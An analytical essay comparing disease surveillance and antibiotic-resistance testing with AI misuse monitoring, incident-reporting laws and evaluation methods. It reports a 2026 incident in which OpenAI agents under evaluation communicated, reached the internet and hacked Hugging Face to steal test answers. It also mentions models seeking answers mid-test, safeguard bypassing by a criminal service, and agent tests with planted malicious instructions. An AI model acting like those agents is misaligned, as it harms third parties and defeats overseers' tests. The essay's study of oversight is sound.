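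Han and colleagues simulated COVID-19 in a population of a million modelled on Zambia. They introduced a new variant at a very low level, followed it for 90 days, and varied how many people were tested, which hospitals sent samples and what share of the samples were sequenced. Sequencing a larger share of samples helped up to about 10%, but very little beyond that. Raising testing from 27 to 100 per 100,000 people brought detection forward by one to two weeks, even when only one large hospital supplied the samples. Including a quarter of the large hospitals brought it forward by another one to three weeks, and reduced the largest error in the estimate of the variant's share from more than 50% to 20% or less.

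This is a simulation, but what happened with Omicron is consistent with it. In November 2021, South Africa was running 51 tests per 100,000 people a day, one of the highest rates in Africa. Its scientists needed only ten days to get from specimen to report, but that speed could not make up for the weeks before the first useful swab was taken. Omicron had probably emerged six to eight weeks before anyone detected it, and by mid-November it accounted for more than 80% of infections in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg.

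### The spread of BA.3.2

BA.3, a minor relative of the first Omicron viruses, disappeared in mid-2022 after laboratories had recorded only about 760 sequences of it. In November 2024, a swab from a five-year-old boy in South Africa contained a descendant, BA.3.2, with dozens of new mutations. Dor, Kekana and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and genomic characterisation of BA.3.2*, found no intermediate genomes from the roughly three years in between. According to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, genetic analysis suggests that BA.3.2 emerged between December 2023 and July 2024, at least four months before anyone sampled it.

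*Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*, a March 2026 CDC report by Shakya, Ma and colleagues, follows the variant from there. The table combines the report's account with dates from the CDC's supplementary list of first detections.

| First find | Sample taken | Reported | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in South Africa | November 2024 | 10 March 2025 | 106 |
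| Traveller from the Netherlands to San Francisco | 17 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 10 |
| Sewage in Rhode Island | 11 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 9 |
| Patient in the United States | 4 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 32 |

Americans learned of BA.3.2 in their sewage 46 days before they learned of it in a patient. Half of that lead came from where officials sampled, since the sewage sample was collected 23 days before the patient sample. The other half came from faster processing. Across all countries, the median time from a country's first respiratory specimen to a public report was 18 days, ranging from 3 days in Slovenia to 123 in Mozambique.

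By 11 February 2026, laboratories had found BA.3.2 in 132 sewage samples from 25 states, but in only five patients from four states. In most states they found it in sewage many weeks before they found it in any patient, and Shakya and colleagues call this an effective early warning. That seems fair, but part of the lead reflects how little clinical sequencing was left. Submissions had been falling since 2023, and between 1 December and 11 February the national programme had 2,579 sequences, or about 250 a week. BA.3.2 made up 0.19% of them. At that level, a week's 250 random sequences have a 38% chance of including it. Sewage was also a good place to look because laboratories already knew from the South African swab which mutations to search for.

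Airport sampling was also valuable because it could detect variants from countries that published few sequences. In November 2025 a traveller from Kenya brought BA.3.2 to the United States, when nobody had published a Kenyan SARS-CoV-2 sequence since July. Mozambique had even less data. Its one BA.3.2 genome, from March 2025, was its only SARS-CoV-2 sequence between February and December of that year. If BA.3.2 had caused 1% of infections there, a single random sample would have had a 1% chance of finding it. BA.3.2 was probably much more common than that, though one sample can't show how common.

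Hospital samples can also make a variant look more severe than it is, because hospital patients are more likely to have a specimen taken and sequenced. For this reason, the CDC did not conclude that BA.3.2 causes severe disease, even though two of the first three US patients were older people in hospital.

The slow start did little damage this time. BA.3.2 reached about 30% of sequences in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands without an unusually large wave of illness. The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, April 7* (2026) reported that the variant was still at fairly low levels in the United States in early April 2026, and that reduced sequencing made trends harder to follow. The same system would have had much more trouble with a variant that doubled every week.

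### Where AI misuse comes to light

People who monitor AI misuse also look in several places. Developers that run models on their own computers can see misuse earliest, because they can examine users' requests while an attack is still being prepared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A victim's security team would have found the finished program, but not the automated process that kept changing it.

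A developer could sample its users' conversations at random, and the formula would apply directly. If one conversation in a million involved serious misuse, about three million random conversations would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer would need a larger sample if its software failed to recognise some of the misuse. Samples of this size are plausible, since Anthropic already uses software that summarises large volumes of conversations.

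Like case reports in medical journals, the cases that AI developers publish are useful for learning what can happen, but not how often. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They then choose which cases to describe. The 2026 misuse report describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse".

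Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, come closer to a count. They scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. But they selected these accounts from a larger set of bans because the records were detailed enough to classify, much as a hospital sequences pathogens from the patients it has good specimens from.

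Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts went from about 0.5 in the first half to about 1.3 in the second. For detection to explain all of that, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a big change for one year, so some of the rise is probably real. The researchers also point to an increase in requests that make sense only after a break-in, such as listing the user accounts on a network, but better detection could produce that pattern too, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

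An absence of cases is even harder to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and it credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly limiting harmful cyber work. That may well be right, but finding no cases gives an upper bound on the true rate only if we know how many random samples were checked, and the report doesn't give that number.

Monitoring by account can also attribute an attacker's activity to a legitimate customer. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their activity would have appeared under the company's name.

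Each developer also sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same title warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. If three developers each ban an account from the same operation, adding up their reports counts it three times, and if each finds its own part harmless, the operation isn't counted at all.

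Security firms start with the victims. They can investigate an attack whichever model the attacker used, but they usually arrive after the damage, and only where someone noticed a break-in and called for help. Traces on the victim's computers may not show that AI was involved. Sometimes an AI developer and a security firm report on the same method. The Russian group that Anthropic described took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft had reported on that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did.

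Combining sources in this way is already common. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit, misuse of Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. But overlapping sources can look independent. Guru and colleagues gave some of their results to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, so a reader who finds the same trend in both publications may be looking at the same 832 accounts twice.

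Outside evaluators can measure a capability before anyone has misused it, as the listening tests with cloned voices did. Their work resembles the laboratory studies of BA.3.2, which found that the variant evaded antibodies well but entered lung cells poorly. Those studies helped explain why it spread slowly, but they couldn't measure how many people had it. Evaluators also choose which models and tasks to test, so their results, like a list of banned accounts, aren't a random sample.

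Victims' reports cover harms from every model, including ones that no developer watches. They miss people who are too embarrassed to complain or who never realise they have been cheated. Gallup's household survey is better than police complaints at reaching embarrassed victims, and it comes closest to a random sample. But the public often can't recognise AI. The survey would also be a poor way to find rare harms. A new kind of scam that had reached one household in 10,000 would have about a 40% chance of appearing even once among its 5,173 respondents.

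### Models on private computers

An open-weight model's parameters are available for anyone to download, run and modify. When someone runs the model on their own computer, the developer receives no record of what they ask, so any misuse cannot enter the developer's sample. Examining ten times as many conversations on hosted services would not reveal it, just as sequencing every swab from one hospital would not find a variant in a town that sends that hospital no patients.

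Some supposedly private misuse passes through monitored services. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Such cases give AI monitors a glimpse of activity they don't sample directly, roughly as the traveller from Kenya gave the CDC a glimpse of a place with no sampling of its own. Monitors can't use these cases to estimate how much misuse happens outside monitored services, because criminals who run everything locally don't appear in the data.

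The remaining sampling points still work to some extent. Evaluators can download an open-weight model as easily as criminals can and test it on the day it comes out. Security firms and victims can report harm afterwards. The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report also covers misuse of tools from outside Google. But monitors have no equivalent of sewage sampling that would detect use by people who never contact a developer, an investigator or the police.

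This gap makes developers' own figures harder to interpret. If a company tightens its safeguards and then bans fewer accounts, criminals may have given up, or they may have moved to a model on their own computers. A monitor can't tell which from the company's records alone, and would need to check whether reports from victims and security firms also fell.

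## Getting laboratories, countries and companies to share what they find

Comparing a company's records with those of victims and security firms works only if they all share them, and each may have a good reason not to. A warning about a new threat helps everyone who might meet it, but whoever gives the warning bears most of the cost. Suppose an early report of a new virus saves the world $10 billion, and the reporting country gets 1% of that, or $100 million. If other governments stop flights in response and the country loses $500 million in trade and tourism, reporting has left it $400 million worse off. International health agreements try to offset such losses by rewarding the country that reports, or to make them smaller.

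### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

For decades countries sent flu viruses free to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. The laboratories picked strains for vaccines and passed them to manufacturers. H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, strained this arrangement. By early 2007 it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's government then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without its permission. Indonesia would have had to buy any such vaccine at the market price, and in a pandemic it would have had to wait behind richer countries that had reserved supplies.

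Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories and argued that a country has rights over the viruses found on its territory. Critics replied that this endangered everybody, including Indonesians, because the laboratories could no longer check whether the virus had begun to spread more easily between people. They were right about the danger, but they were also asking Indonesia to keep supplying samples for vaccines it might never get.

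WHO's members took four years to reach a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which they adopted in May 2011. Under the framework, countries promptly send flu viruses with pandemic potential to the network, and a manufacturer that wants them must first sign a contract. Vaccine makers choose their commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it or reserving that share at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, a share set at $28 million a year. WHO signs these contracts ahead of time because a poor country has very little bargaining power once a pandemic has started.

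The framework covers physical samples of flu viruses. A company that builds a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may never need a sample, so it may never have to sign an agreement. No flu pandemic has tested the promises yet, and during one, a government might refuse to let vaccine doses made in its country leave.

### Travel bans after Omicron

South African scientists announced the Omicron variant on 25 November 2021. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries, and four days later the United States barred most travellers from eight. Dutch laboratories soon found the variant in swabs taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the announcement, but the US ban still covered only southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at sequencing, and the country's scientists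 warned that cancelled flights were delaying the chemicals they needed to study the variant.

WHO's International Health Regulations require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency and to justify any travel restrictions they impose. WHO can't fine countries for breaking either rule, so a government deciding whether to report next time has little to guide it beyond what happened in 2021.

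Sharing findings can also hurt scientists at home. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the first public SARS-CoV-2 genome on 11 January 2020. The next day, the authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification".

### How GISAID gets scientists to share

Many researchers hold data back simply because a better-equipped rival may publish first. Anyone can download a genome anonymously from GenBank, the main open database. The GISAID database opened in 2008, partly in response to the Indonesian dispute. Its users must register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced each sample, to try to involve them in the research, and not to pass the data on. Contributors keep their rights in the data.

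*Global landscape of SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance and data sharing* (Chen, Azman and colleagues, 2022) reports that GISAID held 4.8 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes by the end of October 2021. The researchers also compared official counts of the main variants in 62 countries with the sequences in public databases. In 23 countries, the databases held less than half as many sequences as the official counts. This shortfall was more common in poorer countries (9 of 16) than in rich ones (9 of 33). Some of the counted cases had no sequence to share, because some official counts of Alpha included cases that laboratories had identified by PCR alone.

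The sequences also arrived with little information attached. About 84% lacked a description of how the laboratory had chosen its samples, and more than 95% lacked clinical details such as symptoms or vaccination status. An analyst who downloads a hundred Delta genomes from one city often can't tell whether they came from a random sample or from a single outbreak in a care home.

The conditions that reassure contributors have annoyed other users. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to use fully open databases, partly because GISAID's ban on redistribution makes it hard to publish an analysis together with its data. In a worse dispute in March 2023, researchers outside China noticed that a Chinese team had uploaded sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan, some of which contained raccoon dog DNA. They downloaded the sequences, told WHO and published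 an analysis, while the Chinese team had the data removed from view. GISAID accused the outside researchers of breaking its terms by publishing before the Chinese team, and temporarily suspended their access. The researchers said they had offered to collaborate. The rule, meant to protect small laboratories from being scooped, had also helped a contributor control evidence about how the pandemic began.

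### The unfinished annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to extend the flu bargain to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would aim to offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The members left the detailed terms to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex.

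The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July, African countries and the European Union proposed rival models. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts, but they differ on where the data should be held and when a company starts to owe something in return. These questions are connected because if a company can download a sequence anonymously, nobody will know to ask it for vaccines later.

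*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a September session ended without consensus on the laboratories, the databases or the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", although delegates thought positions were converging. On 13 November the members again promised a text for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they meet that date, the wider bargain will arrive twenty years after Indonesia's refusal, and countries will still have to ratify it.

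The United States will probably stay outside. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, and the order that began the withdrawal also ended US participation in the negotiations. The CDC had long been one of the few centres that analyse flu viruses from around the world for WHO's vaccine reviews. Its laboratories can still exchange viruses with the other centres, but that now depends largely on what the US government allows.

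### What AI developers have to report

Lawmakers have been more direct with AI companies, ordering them to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU AI Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

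| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National market-surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
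| Start date | 2 August 2026 in the original Act | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The European date may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, for most uses until December 2027 at the latest, and Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports.

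New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and lawmakers began rewriting it the following month, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts. The amended law adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds. Two involve death or injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters and the other after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

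The first major incident to test this definition, in July 2026, fell outside it. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased model, with the usual safeguards switched off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

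After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure. New York will require reports much sooner, but it defines incidents the same way, so it probably would not have received a report about this attack either.

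### Which health arrangement has an AI counterpart

Among measures for AI incident reporting, protecting the reporter comes closest to what South Africa would have needed. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report in confidence. A developer can therefore admit to a failure without the bad publicity of an open announcement.

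The protection has gaps, though. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) directs the office that receives reports to consider passing them to the attorney general, the official who can sue developers for violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. The final law covers employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers one is in a weaker position, somewhat like a scientist whose government does not want to hear about a new virus.

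No neutral repository exists yet, but one looks feasible. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is open to everyone, but it mostly holds what journalists found, while the confidential reports will be held by separate government offices. Illinois has also passed a reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Narayan proposes that states exchange reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials, but outside researchers would still have only the yearly summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later.

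GISAID's conditions suggest a way to give researchers access to the reports. Researchers could register by name, agree not to pass the reports on, and read them with the companies' names removed. A company would be harder to anonymize than a hospital patient, because so few companies train frontier models that a reader could often guess which one was involved.

AI reporting has almost no counterpart to the benefits a country can get in return for virus samples. Indonesia had a virus that vaccine makers wanted, and it wanted vaccine in return. An AI developer gets little from the office that receives its report. The most useful thing to offer it would probably be other developers' reports, since each company sees only part of what attackers do. But according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, SB 53 lets officials forward reports only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government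 and state agencies, and not to rivals that could fix the same weakness.

### Why not simply compel them?

There is a strong case for requiring companies to report instead of coaxing them. A legislature can order OpenAI to report and fine it if it refuses, which it can't do to a sovereign state like Indonesia. Compulsory reports on self-driving cars in California recorded collisions in months when the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded none. California's legislature also found that AI developers' voluntary disclosures were not all consistent or sufficient (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the finding).

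But a law can compel only the reports it describes, and the Hugging Face attack fell outside the description. The law also relies on the company to notice an incident. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which gives a manager a reason not to look closely at a strange log. Automated monitoring doesn't remove this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The fines are also small. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer, which is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million a year.

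Much larger fines would make concealment more expensive, but they could also make employees more careful about what they write down. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems are meant both to teach and to punish, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. They suggest running a separate system for each. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported, although reporting is voluntary. It surely helps that pilots aren't blamed for these collisions.

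This suggests that AI incident reporting should be compulsory for serious harm, and voluntary and protected for near misses, with a different office running each system. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used near-miss system for AI. The Hugging Face attack would have been a suitable case to report to one.

Governments also can't compel laboratories in other countries to report what happens there. California can't make a Chinese laboratory report an accident in China, so getting that report is again a matter between states. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel lets a government send a warning quickly if it wants to. But a government that reports an accident at one of its leading laboratories also reveals something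 about what that laboratory can do, and it may expect its rival to respond with new restrictions instead of help.

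## Making results from different laboratories comparable

Sharing a result helps only if the recipients can compare it with their own results. Bacteriologists have worked on this problem for decades. A drug-resistant infection usually looks like any other until a laboratory tests it, and two careful laboratories can get different results from the same bacterium.

### How a laboratory decides that a bacterium is resistant

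A technician spreads a patient's blood or urine on a plate of nutrients and incubates the plate overnight. Single bacteria grow into visible colonies. The technician picks one colony and grows more bacteria from it, producing a pure culture that bacteriologists call an isolate.

Next, the technician puts the same number of bacteria into a row of small wells that contain broth and an antibiotic. The concentration doubles from each well to the next, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 milligrams per litre (mg/L). One extra well contains no antibiotic. If nothing grows there, the bacteria were dead or the broth was bad, and the test is void. After about 18 hours, the technician looks for cloudy wells. The lowest concentration that prevents visible growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. An isolate that grows at 2 mg/L but not at 4 mg/L has an MIC of 4 mg/L.

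A doctor can't tell from the MIC alone whether a drug will work, because that also depends on how much of the drug reaches the infection. Expert committees therefore compare MICs with drug levels in the body and treated patients' outcomes to set a breakpoint, the drug concentration that divides susceptible from resistant bacteria. The laboratory compares the isolate's MIC with the breakpoint and reports a category, usually S for susceptible, R for resistant or I for a category in between.

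Most laboratories take their breakpoints from the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) or the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) in the United States, and the two sets sometimes differ. For example, an *E. coli* isolate with an MIC of 4 mg/L for meropenem, a drug that hospitals keep for serious infections, counts as resistant under CLSI's breakpoints but as treatable with a high dose under EUCAST's.

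### What happens when the line moves

Suppose a hospital tests 100 isolates against one drug:

| MIC (mg/L) | 1 or less | 2 | 4 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates | 80 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

For the same set of bacteria, resistance is 5% if "resistant" means a minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) above 4, and 20% if it means an MIC above 1. When a committee changes the cutoff, a hospital can recalculate its old figures only if it kept the MICs and not just category letters such as R for resistant.

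Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the antibiotic has lost strength in storage, bacteria survive what looks like a higher dose. If every MIC reads one step too high, the seven isolates with a true MIC of 4 are recorded as 8. Counting isolates above 4 as resistant, the hospital then reports 12% resistance instead of 5%.

CLSI made a change of this kind in January 2008 for penicillin and *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia. The old breakpoint classed an isolate as susceptible only if 0.06 mg/L of penicillin or less stopped its growth. That limit suits meningitis, because little penicillin reaches the fluid around the brain, but much more reaches the lungs. CLSI raised the limit to 2 mg/L for patients without meningitis who receive penicillin by injection. When the CDC applied both breakpoints to isolates from 2006 and 2007, the new one raised the susceptible share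 from 74.7% to 93.2% and lowered the resistant share from 10.3% to 1.2%. Anyone who compared percentages published before and after the change would therefore have seen a large drop in resistance caused by the new breakpoint.

In 2019 EUCAST changed the meaning of the category "I". It had stood for "intermediate", which could mean that the effect was uncertain, that a higher dose would work, that the drug would work where the body concentrates it, or that the result was too close to the cutoff to be reliable. EUCAST's *Definitions of S, I and R* now defines it as "susceptible, increased exposure": treatment is likely to succeed if a higher dose, or the drug's concentration at the site of infection, increases the bacteria's exposure to it. EUCAST describes this as moving "I" from what was in effect a second level of resistance to a second level of susceptibility.

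The letter stayed the same, which can cause mistakes. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients, needs a high dose of many drugs. EUCAST deliberately set the limit for S at 0.001 mg/L, too low to test, so that laboratories never report the bacterium as S for those drugs. IACMAC's *Clinical breakpoints*, a Russian microbiology association's copy of the guidance, explains that doctors can still treat these infections with the right dose. An analyst who counts everything except S as resistant, which was once common practice, would find 100% resistance. A doctor who misreads the letter may choose meropenem when an older drug at a high dose would work.

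Grouping I with R can still be the right choice. *Changing carbapenemase distribution in Klebsiella pneumoniae and Escherichia coli in the EU/EEA* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), pools the two categories for 1,139 *Klebsiella* isolates. The survey looks for genes that help bacteria destroy carbapenems, the drug family that includes meropenem. Pooling suits this purpose because these genes can spread even from bacteria that a high dose would still kill. But not all 1,139 isolates represent untreatable infections.

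### Keeping laboratories in step

A standard method specifies the broth, the number of bacteria, the temperature and the incubation time, because each can change the MIC. It can't guarantee that a given batch of broth is good or that the technician followed the instructions.

To check that their results are comparable, laboratories test a control strain, a bacterium whose minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) is already well known. For example, the MIC of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for *E. coli* ATCC 25922 should fall between 0.004 and 0.016 mg/L. A laboratory that gets 0.06 mg/L has a problem with its materials or its work, and it should hold back patients' results until it finds the cause.

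A blind panel is a harder test than a control strain because the technician does not know the right answers in advance. An organiser sends coded isolates to many laboratories, which are supposed to treat them like patients' samples, and compares their answers with its own. This checks the whole testing process, including the final category assigned to each isolate. A laboratory that uses an outdated breakpoint table could get the control strain right every day and still fail the panel.

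EARS-Net, the European surveillance network for resistance, offers its laboratories such a panel and collects their routine results. Every EU and EEA country reported for 2024, according to ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025). The network can express resistance as infections per 100,000 people as well as a percentage of isolates. If resistant and susceptible infections both double, the percentage stays the same even though twice as many people fall ill.

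EU governments had aimed for a 5% fall in infections with resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, but Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports an estimated 72% rise between 2019 and 2025. WHO also found that 16 of the 51 countries it examined still lack a standardised national approach.

### The global figures and their gaps

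WHO collects national results through its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS). WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections and includes data for 2023 from 104 countries, up from 25 in 2016. It reports that about one in six bacterial infections was resistant, but this is the median across 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug, and the rates vary widely. Worldwide, 75% of gonorrhoea infections were resistant to ciprofloxacin, but only 0.3% were resistant to ceftriaxone.

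Results for single drugs are more useful to a doctor. In bloodstream infections, 55.2% of *K. pneumoniae* and 44.8% of *E. coli* resisted third-generation cephalosporins, which are common first choices in hospitals. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of *K. pneumoniae* that resisted imipenem, another carbapenem, grew by about 15% a year, a rate that doubles the share in five years.

Only 7 of 35 countries in the Americas and 10 of 27 in the Western Pacific reported data for 2023. Of the 104 countries that reported worldwide, 48 had all the parts of a surveillance system that WHO recommends, including quality checks on the national reference laboratory and the wider network. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that only 36% of countries have a reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi.

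Countries that test less also report more resistance, with a correlation of −0.74. Some of them surely do have more resistance, but when only a few large hospitals test, they mostly test patients whose earlier treatment failed. If such a country extends testing to ordinary clinics, its resistance percentage may fall even if resistance is just as common as before. Standardizing laboratory methods can't correct this bias, because each laboratory may have measured its own isolates perfectly.

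### One AI model, many scores

An AI evaluation also gives a model a series of increasingly difficult tasks and records how far it gets. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that evaluators use to bring out the model's full ability. Evaluators usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

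In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how performance on hacking tasks changes with the number of tokens a model can use. It measured performance by time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls below 80%. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million.

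The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so testing at a fixed budget underestimates their abilities more than those of older models. The effect varies by subject. On one set of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators publish a curve of scores against budget and compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

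A test can also be too easy to measure the limit of a model's ability. The tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks take a person up to 12 hours, and AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models from spring 2026, succeeded almost every time on the longest ones. Bacteriologists have the same problem when an isolate grows even in the well with the most antibiotic. If that concentration is 8, the isolate's MIC is above 8, but it could be 16 or 500.

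The scoring method also changes the result. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, an evaluator who averages the attempts reports 20%. One who gives it ten independent tries and counts at least one success as a pass reports 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry without penalty, and the first to a company that needs a reliable assistant.

Test items also leak. If the questions and answers are on the internet when a developer collects training data, the model may have memorized them. Some models look for answers during the test, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

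### The government institutes test together

Ideally, government institutes in different countries would get the same results when they test the same model. Nine national governments and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run joint testing exercises since 2024. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one Meta model. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

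The third exercise tested agents, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts. In the Singapore-led part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless but involved a file with hidden malicious instructions, or could expose private data if the agent was careless. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or completed the harmless one safely.

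The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. With 156 tasks, each run once, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The report also gives two different figures for the larger model in English, 57.1% in the Canadian institute's chapter and 60% in the French one.

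Two other AI models judged the results, and human annotators checked their judgments. The better judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, both judges were usually too lenient. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. If two institutes used different judges, their results for the same model could easily differ by more than the model's results differ between two languages.

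The smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaking private data. The Canadian institute suspects that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. A bacteriologist would check for a similar problem by seeing whether the bacteria grow in a well without antibiotic. An AI evaluator could give the agent a harmless task that needs the same tools and language. If the agent fails that too, its failure to cause harm isn't evidence that it is safe.

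Britain led the other part, on hacking. The institutes tested two open-weight models on two sets of puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. They agreed on a baseline of 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

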